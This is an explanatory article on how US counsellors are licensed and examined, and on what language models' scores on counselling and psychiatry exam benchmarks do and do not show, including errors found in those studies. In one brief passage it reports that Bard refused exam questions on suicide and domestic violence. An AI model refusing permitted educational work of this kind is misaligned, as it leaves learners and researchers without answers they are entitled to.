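# What licensing-exam scores show about language models as counsellors

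## How counsellors are licensed and what the exam is for

To work independently as a counsellor in the United States, a person needs a state licence, and every state requires a written exam as part of the licensing process. The National Board for Certified Counselors (NBCC) produces the two exams used. The National Counselor Examination (NCE) is a multiple-choice test of counselling knowledge, and the National Clinical Mental Health Counseling Examination (NCMHCE) consists of multiple-choice questions about written case studies. Some states specify one exam, some require both and some let the candidate choose, according to *State Licensure Services* from the Center for Credentialing & Education (CCE), the NBCC affiliate that administers the exams.

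Language models, the AI systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are trained on text and answer in text. They have become good at exam questions, and one has scored 94% on practice questions for a counselling licensing exam, which people must pass before a state will let them practise. Whether that score shows the model is qualified to counsel depends on what the exam measures and on how much of a counsellor's fitness the state checks by other means.

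A score like the 94% is the share of questions a model answers correctly on an exam benchmark, a fixed set of licensing-style questions. Researchers have to use practice material because NBCC keeps its live questions confidential. Under NBCC's *Candidate Handbook for National Certified Counselor Certification* (2024), candidates may not copy the questions or discuss them with anyone else.

### The steps to a licence

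Requirements differ between states. Texas is a convenient example because its regulators publish the whole sequence, with hours.

Becoming a licensed counsellor begins with a graduate degree. For its full licence, the licensed professional counselor (LPC), Texas requires a programme of 60 semester hours, according to Texas A&M University-Commerce's *Professional Counselor Licensure (LPC)*. Passing the courses shows that students have studied the material and satisfied their teachers.

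The degree must also include work with clients. The Texas Administrative Code sets the minimum at 300 hours, at least 100 of them in direct counselling. Programmes accredited by CACREP, the Council for Accreditation of Counseling and Related Educational Programs, require more. Under *Section 4*, CACREP's fieldwork standards, students first complete a 100-hour practicum, including 40 hours with actual clients, and then a 600-hour internship, including 240 hours with clients. They meet a supervisor every week, for about an hour alone or with one other student and for about an hour and a half in a group. Supervision must include recordings or live observation of the student's sessions, and the programme evaluates the student's counselling performance. This is the first point on the route to a licence when someone must watch the candidate talk to a client. Programmes must also have a policy for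 dismissing students, so a poor evaluation can lead to dismissal before the student is licensed.

In Texas, a graduate who wants to see clients takes the exam and then applies for an associate licence. The Texas Behavioral Health Executive Council's *LPC Associate* lists what the application contains: the practicum record, an NCE or NCMHCE score, a certificate from a separate exam on Texas law, a signed agreement with a supervisor, fingerprints, and a report from the National Practitioner Data Bank, a federal record of malpractice payments and disciplinary actions. The NCE or NCMHCE score gives the state a measure of knowledge that does not depend on which university taught the candidate. A graduate who passes and whose application is otherwise in order may counsel only under supervision.

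After the exam, which takes an afternoon, comes the longest step, supervised practice. The Texas State Board of Examiners of Professional Counselors' *Supervised Experience Documentation Form* (2026) requires an associate to complete 3,000 supervised hours over at least 18 months, including 1,500 hours of direct contact with clients. The Texas Administrative Code allows only time actually spent counselling to count towards the 1,500 hours. The associate gets at least four hours of supervision a month, no more than half of it in a group. After assessing the associate's work over this period, the supervisor must also state whether they recommend the associate for independent practice, based on competence, ethical conduct and readiness. A supervisor who answers no must explain why and attach written records of the concerns.

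Counsellors remain accountable for their conduct after they are licensed. The Texas Behavioral Health Executive Council's *Rules* (2026) cover informed consent, confidentiality, boundaries with clients and sexual misconduct, and include a schedule of sanctions. Under Section 503.401 of the Texas Occupations Code, counsellors who break the rules or the code of ethics face discipline. *Section 507.301* lets the council revoke, suspend or refuse to renew their licences.

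The council uses these powers on problems that an exam would often miss. Texas Public Radio's *Texas council says more resources needed to address complaints against behavioral health* (2026) put the backlog at about 1,000 complaints across counselling, psychology, social work and family therapy. The council's executive director, Darrel Spinks, said the three largest categories were violations of the standard of care, sexual misconduct and unlicensed practice, which together make up about half of the complaints the council receives. A test of knowledge may screen out some of the ignorance behind standard-of-care complaints, but it can do little about sexual misconduct, because the offender presumably knows the rule.

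To renew their licences, Texas counsellors must complete 24 hours of continuing education in each renewal period, at least six of them in ethics, and pass the exam on Texas law again, according to the Texas Behavioral Health Executive Council's *Renewing an LPC License*. They do not have to retake the NCE.

### The National Counselor Examination

The NCE dates from 1983. It now has 200 four-option questions, and candidates have 225 minutes to answer them. Only 160 questions count towards the score, and NBCC uses the other 40 to try out material for later exams. Wrong answers carry no penalty. NBCC's *National Counselor Examination* lists the exam's six domains and their weights. Counselling skills and interventions (30%) and areas of clinical focus, meaning diagnoses and common client problems (29%), make up more than half the exam. Core counselling attributes, which include genuineness and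 empathetic responding, make up 8%, or 13 scored questions.

A new version of the exam begins on 1 July 2027. NBCC's *Examination Specifications* (2026) cuts it to 170 questions, 30 of them unscored, and keeps the time at 225 minutes. Each question will have three options, so blind guessing will yield about a third of the marks, up from a quarter. NBCC based the new outline on a "work analysis", a survey of the profession that it ran in 2024 and 2025 using interviews, eight focus groups and a questionnaire that more than 14,000 counsellors answered. The survey produced a list of 101 tasks that a new counsellor must be able to do, sorted into six new domains.

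| Domain from July 2027 | Share of questions | Tasks in the domain include | Skills listed include |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional development and counsellor self-awareness | 15% | Seeking supervision; assessing one's own risk of burnout | Awareness of one's own body language |
| Intake and assessment | 18% | Obtaining informed consent; assessing risk to self and others | Conducting a diagnostic interview |
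| Treatment planning and continuity of care | 15% | Setting goals with the client; planning for relapse | Case conceptualisation |
| Provision of counselling interventions | 20% | Crisis intervention; resolving ruptures in the relationship | Empathy; use of silence |
| Indirect client care | 12% | Writing clinical notes; working with other providers | Completing case notes |
| Legal and ethical compliance | 20% | Following ethics codes; handling insurance claims | Maintaining confidentiality |

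Nearly a third of the new exam is about law, ethics, records and coordination with other people. These are part of the job, and a counsellor who gets them wrong can do harm. But only a fifth of the questions come from the domain that covers most of what happens between counsellor and client during treatment.

NBCC says the purpose of the new NCE is to test an entry-level counsellor's "ability to retain and recall critical Counseling knowledge". NBCC's *Exam Development*, a page about its exams in general, gives the broader aim of evaluating foundational knowledge, clinical reasoning and decision-making in the interest of public safety. The narrower description is the better guide to the NCE because it comes from the document that sets the exam's content.

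The skills NBCC lists include empathy, silence, active listening, reading nonverbal cues and repairing a rupture, which is a breakdown in the relationship between counsellor and client. NBCC offers its lists as guidance for preparation and ties the exam itself only to the domain weights, so a particular skill may not come up. Because every question is multiple choice, candidates can only answer questions about these skills rather than demonstrate them.

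In a sample question that NBCC publishes for the current exam, candidates choose how a counsellor would build a therapeutic alliance, the working bond with a client. The options are to offer solutions, determine treatment goals, provide a release of information or "give an empathetic response". The last is evidently the correct answer. A candidate earns the mark by recognising that empathy is called for, without having to find words that a frightened or angry person would experience as empathetic.

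NBCC derives the exam's pass mark from a hypothetical "minimally qualified candidate". This person has graduated from a counselling programme, or is well advanced in one, and has taken courses in areas such as helping relationships, group counselling and assessment.

### Where the pass mark comes from

NBCC sets the mark by the Angoff method, a standard procedure in professional testing. A panel of experienced practitioners goes through the exam one question at a time. For each question, every panellist estimates the probability that a minimally qualified candidate would answer correctly. An easy question about confidentiality might get 0.95, an obscure one about research design 0.40. Adding up one panellist's estimates gives the number of correct answers that this panellist expects from someone who only just deserves to pass. The panel's mark is the average over its members:

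pass mark = (1/*J*) × Σ*ⱼ* Σ*ᵢ* *pᵢⱼ*

Here *J* is the number of panellists and *pᵢⱼ* is panellist *j*'s estimate for question *i*. As a hypothetical example, if the estimates average 0.65 over 140 scored questions, the pass mark is 91 correct answers.

NBCC uses many forms of the exam, each with different questions, and some forms are harder than others. Statisticians equate the forms by estimating how they differ in difficulty and adjusting the raw pass mark to match, so a candidate with a harder form might need 88 correct answers where another needs 91. For the 2027 exam, NBCC will convert raw scores to a scale from 100 to 500, with the pass mark at 360 on every form. It warns candidates not to read the scaled score as a percentage, since a score of 400 does not mean 80% correct.

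Other credentialing bodies use similar methods. IC&RC, which runs exams for addiction counsellors, also uses a modified Angoff study, reports scores on a scale from 200 to 800 with 500 needed to pass, and tells candidates that passing doesn't require a fixed percentage of correct answers.

It is therefore hard to say whether a model has "passed", because a researcher's set of practice questions has not normally been through an expert panel or an equating study, and so has no official pass mark. A model that scores 94% would probably pass anyway, since a panel is unlikely to expect that much of a barely qualified graduate. For a model that scores in the sixties or seventies, the result could depend on where the panel set the mark. The mark is based on the least knowledgeable person the panel would still let through, so it is not designed to identify good counsellors.

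### The case-study exam

The NCMHCE, which NBCC developed in the early 1990s, goes further than the NCE by assessing whether counsellors can apply what they know to clinical practice. According to NBCC's *National Clinical Mental Health Counseling Examination*, the present version has 11 case studies with 9 to 15 questions each. One case is unscored, and 100 questions count towards the score. Each case consists of an intake summary and two later counselling sessions, and each of these three parts opens with a narrative. NBCC's *Candidate Handbook for State Licensure* (2024) places the questions at the level of application and above in Bloom's taxonomy, a ranking of thinking tasks that starts with recall. Core counselling attributes carry 15% of the exam's weight, nearly twice their share of the NCE.

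From July 2027, this exam will have 10 cases and 130 to 150 questions, 30 to 50 of them unscored, according to NBCC's *Examination Specifications* (2026). Each question will still have four options, and the exam will use the same scale and pass mark as the new NCE. NBCC designs the cases to replicate the actual work of counsellors, and they require judgment about a particular client, unlike a question about the stages of group therapy. But the cases are written in advance, so a candidate's poor choice in the first session does not affect how the client responds in the second.

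### What a score can be evidence of

Testing specialists discuss these limits as questions of validity. *Validity*, the opening chapter of the Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing, a reference text shared by US testing organisations, defines it as how far evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of test scores for a particular use. Anyone who calls the NCE "valid" therefore needs to say for which interpretation and use. When people interpret one score in two ways, such as a description of what someone can do now and a prediction of how they will do later, each interpretation needs its own evidence.

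The 94% score is reasonable evidence that the model can pick out the right answer to most questions about counselling knowledge, since that is close to what the researchers observed. But until someone shows that higher scores go with better outcomes for clients, the score alone is no evidence that people who bring their troubles to the model will be better off.

The evidence NBCC cites in its handbook supports the exam's content validity, which means that its questions cover the right material. Large surveys of counsellors establish which tasks matter, and the questions follow that list. This evidence doesn't show whether people with higher scores do the work better. That is a matter of predictive validity, which is how well a score forecasts a later outcome, such as how clients fare. Researchers estimate it by collecting scores, measuring the outcome later and calculating the correlation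 between the two. A correlation near 1 would mean that the score forecasts the outcome almost perfectly, and one near 0 that it is of almost no use.

*Educational Measurement* (2026), a reference work on testing, describes licensing as a way to give the public evidence that a practitioner meets professional standards. It treats required exams as one of the credentials that the licensing body has to verify.

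Miller's pyramid, devised by the American medical educator George Miller, divides professional competence into four levels: knows, knows how, shows how and does. Suppose a client hints at suicide. A counsellor who knows can list the risk factors. One who knows how can read a written account of the client and choose a sensible next step. One who shows how carries out the conversation while an assessor watches, perhaps with an actor as the client. The top level, does, is what the counsellor does with real clients in ordinary practice.

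The NCE mostly tests the bottom level of the pyramid, with some questions that reach "knows how", while the NCMHCE mainly tests "knows how". Neither exam can test the higher levels, because candidates only choose among written options. In Texas, the evidence for those levels comes from the teachers who assess a student's practicum, the supervisor who signs for 3,000 hours of work and, when things go wrong, the clients who complain.

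## How language models score on counselling exam questions

Researchers have built a benchmark for each of the two US counselling exams. PsychCounsel-Bench has short knowledge questions like those in the NCE, and CounselingBench has questions about written cases like those in the NCMHCE. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored highest in both studies, with 94% on PsychCounsel-Bench and 78% on CounselingBench.

*Professional Certification Benchmark Dataset* (2023), which slightly predates both sets, tested GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on a wide range of professional exams. It counted any score above 70% as a pass and listed the NCE among the exams on which a model did competently.

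### Short questions in the style of the NCE

For *PsychCounsel-Bench*, Zeng (2025) collected multiple-choice questions from public exam material on the internet, reworded them with a GPT model and had psychology experts check and correct the results. The experts also wrote some new questions, but Zeng does not say how many. The finished set has 2,252 questions, averaging 24 words before the options. About half have four options, as on the NCE, and nearly all the rest have five.

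In the example question Zeng prints, a woman called Juanita is sociable, relaxed and energetic, and the test-taker has to classify her using the psychologist Hans Eysenck's personality dimensions. The correct answer is "extroverted and stable". The wrong options include "passive-aggressive" and "intrinsically motivated", which are not positions on Eysenck's dimensions. The question tests textbook knowledge and does not involve anyone who needs counselling.

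Zeng tested 16 models:

| Model | Share of questions correct |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 91.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 90.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 88.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 85.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 85.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.5% |
| Llama 2 70B | 76.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.7% |
| Gemma 7B | 70.7% |
| Llama 2 13B | 32.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B and 14B | 26.2% each |

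The number before the B in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts. GPT-4o answered 2,125 questions correctly and 127 incorrectly. With this many questions, chance could move its score by about one percentage point either way, so its lead over Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, is probably real. But a GPT model had reworded the questions, and Zeng did not check whether this gave OpenAI's models an advantage.

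Zeng puts the NCE's pass mark at about 70% and concludes that only the most advanced ("frontier") models can currently meet the standard. Zeng says small models have too few parameters and too little specialised training. The evidence that only frontier models can pass is mostly in the last row of the table, and it is unsound.

### Four identical results

Four models each got 590 of the 2,252 questions right, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. They also have identical figures on every other measure that Zeng reports, including 6.86% for weighted precision and 10.88% for weighted F1. We can work out the reason for the match from these two measures.

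Precision and recall are calculated separately for each answer position (option 1, option 2 and so on). The precision for option 1 is the share of the model's "option 1" answers that were correct. The recall is the share of questions with option 1 as the correct answer on which the model chose it. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The weighted versions average these figures over all the options, weighting each option by the share of questions for which it is correct.

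Suppose a program records the same option for every question, whatever the question is, and that this option happens to be correct 26.2% of the time. Its precision is then 0.262. Its recall is 1, because the program never misses a question where that option is correct. Every other option scores zero. So:

- accuracy = 0.262
- weighted precision = 0.262 × 0.262 = 0.0686
- weighted F1 = 0.262 × (2 × 0.262 × 1 / 1.262) = 0.1088

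These are exactly the published figures. The four results differ from what random guessing would produce, although Zeng describes them as close to it. Random guessing would get about 22.6% of the questions right, given the mix of four and five options, and would have a weighted precision of at least about 20%, because the guesses would be spread over all the options.

Zeng also counted how often the correct answer was among a model's top two choices. All four models got 47.56%, the fifth figure they share. A fixed order of options would also produce this match.

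Either the four models gave the same answer 2,252 times or the scoring program could not read their answers and used a default. The second explanation seems more likely, since the models come from three developers and would all have had to choose the same option. The results don't measure knowledge of counselling in either case. Model size is also a poor explanation for the scores, because one of the four has 14 billion parameters and Gemma 7B, with half as many, scored 70.7%.

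Llama 2 13B appears to have had the same problem to a lesser degree. Zeng reports a weighted precision of 77.84%, an accuracy of 32.11% and an F1 of 22.12%. A model that gave the default option on about 94% of questions, and was almost always right on the rest, would have a weighted precision of about 78% and a weighted F1 of about 22%. Zeng instead attributes the gap between precision and accuracy to overconfidence in wrong answers.

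Without these five results, every remaining model scores above 70%, except possibly the lowest, Gemma 7B, which is too close to 70% to be sure. Zeng's data therefore support a stronger claim than the paper's: even small models that run on a single graphics card can answer most questions of this type.

### Case questions in the style of the NCMHCE

CounselingBench is a harder test, with 1,612 questions on 138 case studies. Nguyen, Taher and colleagues (2024) took these from the mock exams of three test-preparation companies for their paper *Do Large Language Models Align with Core Mental Health Counseling Competencies?* One case concerns a 26-year-old man with schizophrenia who has stopped taking his medication and believes that "the shadow man" is poisoning his food. The model is given his details, a description of his mental state and the reason he has come, followed by a question with four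 options.

In NBCC's live exam, candidates work through each case in stages, but Nguyen and colleagues gave the models each question separately. In the simplest test, called zero-shot, they prompted the model to act as a knowledgeable student training to be a therapist. The prompt ended just before the answer letter, so the model only had to supply A, B, C or D.

GPT-4o scored 78.0% on this test. Llama 3 70B was the best open model at 71.7%, followed by OpenBioLLM 70B, a version of Llama 3 trained further on medical material, at 69.8%. Six of the 22 models beat the 63% pass mark that Nguyen and colleagues used. They also tried giving the model three worked examples first, asking it to reason step by step, and taking a majority vote over 25 answers. None of these raised GPT-4o's score, and the three examples lowered it to 72.3%.

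For models near the pass mark, passing could depend on the prompt. Llama 3 8B scored 62.2% without examples, 64.3% with three examples and 59.5% when it had to reason before answering. With 1,612 questions, the margin of error around 63% is about 2.4 points either way, so the first two scores are too close to the pass mark to show a clear pass or fail. Only the 59.5% is a clear fail.

Some of the lowest scores probably reflect unreadable answers. Meditron 7B, a medical model, scored 6.6% when asked to reason step by step. Random guessing would score 25%, so lack of knowledge cannot explain the result. The model may often have failed to state a final answer in the expected form.

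Nguyen and colleagues compared 13 medical models with the general models they were built from. The general model did better in 10 of the 13 pairs, and the average gap was 4.2 percentage points, although the researchers had expected medical training to help. They suggest that the medical training material, largely research papers and medical exam questions, contained little about counselling and may have displaced knowledge the models already had.

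GPT-4o scored 16 points lower on CounselingBench than on PsychCounsel-Bench, which may be because applying knowledge to a case is harder than recalling it. The drop could also arise because some of the mock exams' official answers are debatable, in which case even an excellent counsellor would score well below 100%. The results don't show which explanation is right, because Nguyen and colleagues did not have counsellors take the test.

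### Scores by competency

The NCMHCE covers five competencies, and Nguyen and colleagues sorted the questions among them. Their zero-shot results for the three leading models were:

| Competency | Questions | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B | OpenBioLLM 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intake, assessment and diagnosis | 460 | 80.8% | 73.0% | 70.7% |
| Treatment planning | 253 | 75.0% | 68.9% | 70.8% |
| Counselling skills and interventions | 599 | 77.4% | 74.1% | 70.7% |
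| Professional practice and ethics | 274 | 74.9% | 69.9% | 69.3% |
| Core counselling attributes | 23 | 60.8% | 65.0% | 55.6% |

(The question counts add up to 1,609, three short of the full set.)

All three models score lowest in core counselling attributes, the competency closest to empathy and self-awareness. Nguyen and colleagues connect this with language models' difficulty with social and emotional intelligence. That is a natural reading, but it is based on only 23 questions, of which GPT-4o answered 14 correctly (60.8%). The 95% confidence interval, calculated with the usual formula for small samples (the Wilson interval), runs from about 41% to 78%. GPT-4o could therefore be seriously weak in this area, or about as good at these questions as at the rest of the set.

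Llama 2 13B's score of 57.5% for core counselling attributes is also odd, because 13 correct answers out of 23 would be 56.5% and 14 would be 60.9%. Either the number of questions or the scoring method must have differed from the published description.

Nguyen and colleagues also found that, across all 22 models, scores were significantly higher for intake and treatment planning than for the other three competencies. Because their significance test treats the models as the sample, it supports the conclusion that another model would probably do badly on the same 23 questions, but it cannot show that models would do badly on 23 new questions about empathy.

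The counselling skills and interventions category gives a better indication because it is much larger, with 599 questions, and the leading models do well on it. It is Llama 3 70B's best competency, and GPT-4o scores higher on it than on treatment planning. Any trouble these models may have with the human side of counselling does not show up in their scores on these multiple-choice questions.

The competency labels are uncertain. Two psychiatrists independently decided which competency each question tested, and a licensed counsellor cast the deciding vote on the 767 of 1,612 questions (48%) where they disagreed. The psychiatrists agreed on 52% of the questions, compared with about 27% expected if both had labelled at random in the same proportions. With this much disagreement, a gap of a few points between competencies could easily come from the labelling.

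Core counselling attributes carry 15% of the weight of the live exam but make up only 1.4% of CounselingBench. Either the mock exams have few such questions or the annotators tended to classify them as counselling skills. Giving these 23 questions their official weight would lower GPT-4o's total by only two or three points, so it would stay above 63%. The bigger problem is that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about the competency that people most doubt in a machine.

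### Errors in reasoning

Three experts examined 100 wrong answers from Llama 3 70B and 100 from OpenBioLLM 70B, along with the models' written reasoning. They sorted the errors into three types. In a knowledge error, the reasoning relied on a wrong or irrelevant fact. In a context error, it missed or misstated something in the case. In a logical error, it departed from the logic of the expert's explanation.

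| Type of error | Llama 3 70B | OpenBioLLM 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 46 | 29 |
| Context | 21 | 36 |
| Logical | 33 | 35 |

One context error would be awkward in a real session. The model was asked how to make a client more comfortable after talking about the client's interests hadn't worked. It chose immediacy, which means talking openly about what is happening between counsellor and client, even though the case notes showed that the counsellor had already tried this.

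Nguyen and colleagues conclude that general models tend to lack knowledge, while medical models tend to misread the case. They support this with a chi-square test, which adds up the squared differences between observed and expected counts, each divided by the expected count. They report a value of 17.12, with a probability below 0.001 of a difference this large arising by chance. One can reproduce that value by taking Llama's counts as the expected ones:

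(29 − 46)²/46 + (36 − 21)²/21 + (35 − 33)²/33 = 17.12

But Llama's counts are also a sample, and a different set of 100 wrong answers would have given somewhat different numbers. The standard test for comparing two samples allows for this and gives a test statistic of about 7.86 (p ≈ 0.02). This is some evidence that the two models differ, but it is much weaker than the paper reports and gives little support to a general rule about medical training.

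The researchers also measured how closely each model's reasoning resembled the explanations that came with the mock exams. GPT-4o's reasoning was less similar to them than that of several models it had beaten on accuracy. On one 0-to-1 measure of similarity in meaning, GPT-4o scored 0.615 and Llama 3 70B scored 0.769. Style may account for part of the gap. In the paper's example, GPT-4o discusses all four options in turn, while Llama 3 70B explains only why the correct one is correct.

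### Pass marks and human scores

Neither 70% nor 63% is an official pass mark, since NBCC sets the mark separately for each form of the exam. Nguyen and colleagues averaged the pass marks reported for past NCMHCE exams to get 63%, which is a reasonable estimate. Zeng doesn't explain how 70% was chosen.

Both benchmarks also consist of practice material, which may be easier or harder than the live exams. Some of it may have been in the models' training data.

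Nguyen and colleagues treat 90% as expert level, but this figure has a weaker basis than their pass mark because it comes from human experts' scores on two sets of medical exam questions. When they write that the best models fall short of experts, they are comparing GPT-4o's performance on counselling cases with human experts' performance on medical questions. Zeng's introduction also mentions a notable gap between the models and human professionals, especially in contextual judgment and ethical reasoning, but Zeng's experiments include no human participants.

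NBCC, which owns the exam, published better figures in its *National Counselor Examination For Licensure & Certification (NCE) Statistical Summary Report* (2016), which covers 2,549 candidates who took the live NCE. They averaged 110.8 correct answers out of 160, or 69%. The standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread around the average, was 17.3. Scores ranged from 47 to 148.

| Area of the 2016 exam | Average score | Maximum | Average as a share |
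|---|---|---|---|
| Social and cultural diversity | 8.36 | 11 | 76% |
| Group work | 11.73 | 16 | 73% |
| Professional orientation and ethical practice | 21.92 | 30 | 73% |
| Human growth and development | 8.51 | 12 | 71% |
| Helping relationship | 25.15 | 36 | 70% |
| Assessment | 13.50 | 20 | 68% |
| Career development | 12.09 | 19 | 64% |
| Research and program evaluation | 9.58 | 16 | 60% |

If the pass mark had been a flat 70%, or 112 correct answers, about half of these candidates would have failed. A pass mark that high is possible, but it would be severe for an entry-level exam.

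GPT-4o's 94% would be 151 correct answers out of 160, three more than the best of the 2,549 candidates. The comparison is rough, because GPT-4o answered reworded practice questions and the candidates sat the real exam. But GPT-4o scored 25 percentage points above the average candidate, and the practice questions would have to be much easier than the real ones to explain the whole gap. GPT-4o almost certainly recalls counselling knowledge better than the typical person who takes the NCE. NBCC's figures can't serve as a baseline for CounselingBench, which imitates a different exam.

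### Empathy, conversation and ambiguity

Both papers acknowledge that their tests leave out much of what counsellors do. Zeng writes that the questions may not fully capture "interpersonal, empathic, and conversational skills", and that a pass is necessary but not sufficient for competent counselling. The benchmark also does not assess whether a model can explain its reasoning or handle ambiguous or emotionally charged situations, or whether its confidence matches its accuracy.

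Nguyen and colleagues give a similar list that includes empathy, adaptability and nuanced decision-making. They point out that a client's emotional state changes during counselling, so a counsellor must respond to things no exam question could have specified in advance. They strongly advise against using CounselingBench to argue for replacing human professionals, and call such claims premature and potentially harmful, even if models later score higher.

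These concessions follow from the format, because the person who writes a question with one correct option removes most of its ambiguity. This is also true of questions about a counsellor's character. In one of the 23 questions on core counselling attributes, the counsellor and the client have different religious views, and the correct answer is for the counsellor to keep assessing how their own beliefs may affect the counselling. A model can choose that option without being able to act on it, as with NBCC's sample question about empathy.

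*Graph2Counsel* (2026) and *MAGneT* (2025) both train models to counsel and use CounselingBench to check their knowledge. *MAGneT* trained three copies of Llama 3 8B, each on counselling sessions that other models had generated by a different method. The three copies had F1 scores of 0.605, 0.608 and 0.616 on CounselingBench. Nguyen and colleagues had measured an accuracy of 0.622 for the same model without this training. F1 and accuracy are slightly different measures, but the training does not appear to have improved the exam score. A developer would need a different test to find out whether such training had made a model a better counsellor.

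### Other countries and newer models

Early models did much worse on Chinese counselling questions. On 1,096 questions from China's Level 3 national counsellor exam, covering knowledge, analysis and application, the Chinese model GLM-3 scored 46.5% and GPT-4, the predecessor of GPT-4o, scored 46.1%. Good results on US material do not guarantee good results in another language and another country's system.

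Taiwan's psychiatry exam shows more clearly than the US benchmarks whether a model would pass, because researchers could use the real questions and the real pass mark, 60 out of 100. The exam is for doctors specialising in psychiatry, so it covers drugs and brain imaging as well as therapy. *AI in Psychiatric Education and Training From 2016 to 2024*, a research review, describes an early study by Li and colleagues in which GPT-4 scored between 60% and 69% on three psychiatry exams in Mandarin. Google's Bard scored between 36% and 42%, partly because it refused to answer questions on subjects such as suicide and domestic violence.

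*Assessing the Performance of Chatbots on the Taiwan Psychiatry Licensing Examination* (Chang, Su and Liu, 2024) reports how 22 chatbots scored on all 100 questions from the 2024 exam. The average was 60.4, almost exactly the pass mark, and OpenAI's o1-preview scored highest, at 85. Its mistakes included questions on recent amendments to Taiwan's Mental Health Act. *Evaluating chatbots in psychiatry* (Chang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used 160 questions from two years of the exam and left out those on Taiwanese law. On these questions, o1-preview scored 81% and GPT-4o 75%. Some of o1-preview's errors were on questions that most other chatbots answered correctly, and it corrected several of them when the researchers asked it to explain its answer.

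As of early December 2026, no 2026 model appears to have published scores on PsychCounsel-Bench or CounselingBench. GPT-4o, which leads on both, was released in May 2024, so the published results understate what current models can do on these questions.

The closest recent evidence is again from psychiatry. In *Artificial Intelligence in Psychiatry Training*, Çelik, Özer and colleagues (2026) tested nine models in October 2025 on 100 questions, asking each one in five separate sessions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 94%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 92.8% and GPT-5 92.6%. The weakest model, Grok 3, got 84.2%. Çelik and colleagues interpret the results as evidence of strong factual knowledge, not of clinical competence.

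The models averaged 95.6% on short factual questions in the style of Turkey's specialist exam, but 83.8% on questions from the US medical licensing exam, which typically describe a patient and ask for the diagnosis or the next step. The comparison used only 25 questions of each type, so the size of the gap is uncertain. GPT-4o showed a gap in the same direction, missing less than 6% of the questions on PsychCounsel-Bench and 22% on CounselingBench. Case questions therefore leave newer models more room to improve.

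## Experiments that change the form of the exam question

Whoever writes a multiple-choice question picks out the facts that matter, writes down the possible responses and makes sure that exactly one is right, and the task ends once the test-taker has chosen. Clients give a counsellor none of this help. Researchers can estimate how much a language model benefits from it by keeping the content of a question and changing its form. Most of their experiments use medical questions, so they apply to counselling only by analogy, but one is about ethics in mental health care.

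### One remark in two forms

Here is an invented exam question:

> A 61-year-old client lost his wife in the spring and has been sleeping badly. In his third session, he mentions that he has put his papers in order and that his daughter "won't have to worry about me much longer". What should the counsellor do first?
>
> A. Praise him for planning ahead
> B. Ask him directly whether he is thinking about suicide
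> C. Explore his relationship with his daughter
> D. Suggest that he keep a sleep diary

The answer is B. The bereavement and poor sleep are in the question because they are risk factors, and option B explicitly mentions the danger.

Suppose the same man writes to a chatbot that he spent the weekend sorting out his paperwork, that it felt good, and that his daughter won't have to worry about him much longer. He then asks whether he can sign his car over to her without paying tax. A correct and friendly answer about tax would miss the signs that he may be considering suicide.

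| In the exam question | In the message |
|---|---|
| The bereavement and poor sleep are stated | The model doesn't know about them unless it asks |
| The remark comes just before the question | The remark sits in the middle of a request about a car |
| One option mentions suicide | The model has to think of suicide, and also of innocent explanations such as a move to a care home |
| The right response is already written | The model has to find words that are direct but don't scare him off |
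| Exactly one response is right | Several replies could be good, and the wrong tone could spoil any of them |
| The task ends with the choice | He may say yes, laugh it off or get angry, and the model has to deal with that |

Only a conversation can test the last row. Altered exam questions can test some of the others.

### Removing or replacing the options

Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026), in *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, tested 21 models on about 38,000 questions from Polish exams for doctors, dentists, pharmacists and laboratory staff. The originals have five options. The researchers used a program to alter 68% of the questions, each in one of four ways:

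- Some questions list numbered statements and offer combinations of them, such as "1, 3 and 4". The program removed the combinations, so the model had to say which statements were true.
- Some questions have an option such as "answers C and D are correct". The program removed that option and asked for every correct answer.
- In others, it replaced the right answer with "none of the answers is correct".
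- In the rest, it removed the options and asked for an answer in the model's own words. Another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, marked these answers.

Two of the stronger models had these scores on the English version of the final exam for medical graduates, before and after the first three changes:

| Change | Qwen3.5 122B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Combinations removed | 84% → 63% | 77% → 49% |
| All correct answers required | 82% → 51% | 70% → 58% |
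| Right answer replaced by "none" | 89% → 57% | 83% → 14% |

Across all the exams, these three changes lowered the score of Qwen3.5 122B, the best model, from 77% to 47%. The average for the seven general-purpose models fell from 63% to 26%.

These falls exaggerate how much the models depended on the options, because the altered questions are harder for anyone. A blind guess among five options is right one time in five, but only one time in 31 when the task is to judge five statements true or false and at least one is true. Lasik and colleagues tested only models, so we don't know how far doctors' scores would have fallen.

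Scores on the "none" questions are also hard to interpret because a model may tend to choose or avoid that option. MediPhi, a small medical model, rose from 33% to 61% when "none" became the right answer on the Polish version of the same exam. Lasik and colleagues attribute this to the model choosing "none" too often. Llama's 14% could reflect a tendency to avoid it.

Open questions are the closest of the four forms to the bare message, and the best model's score fell less on them. Qwen3.5 122B answered 63% correctly, compared with 75% on the exams in their usual form. Llama 3.3 70B answered 45% correctly, compared with 66%. The comparison is rough because only some questions make sense without options. DeepSeek, which marked the answers, was also lenient. Of the 743 answers that medical experts marked too, it accepted 270 and the experts accepted 220.

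Models can sometimes pick the right answer from the options alone. Lasik and colleagues cite an experiment by Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), who showed models the options without the question. The models beat the baseline in 11 of 12 cases, by as much as 33 percentage points. Sometimes they could infer the question from the options.

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, ran a smaller but more careful version of the "none" test. They took 100 questions from MedQA, a standard set of medical exam questions, and replaced the right answer to each with "None of the other answers". A clinician checked each question and confirmed that "none" was now correct for 68 of them. It was not clearly correct for the other 32, perhaps because another option was defensible once the best one was removed. Lasik and colleagues selected their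 questions by matching patterns in the text, so some of their "none" questions probably have the wrong official answer.

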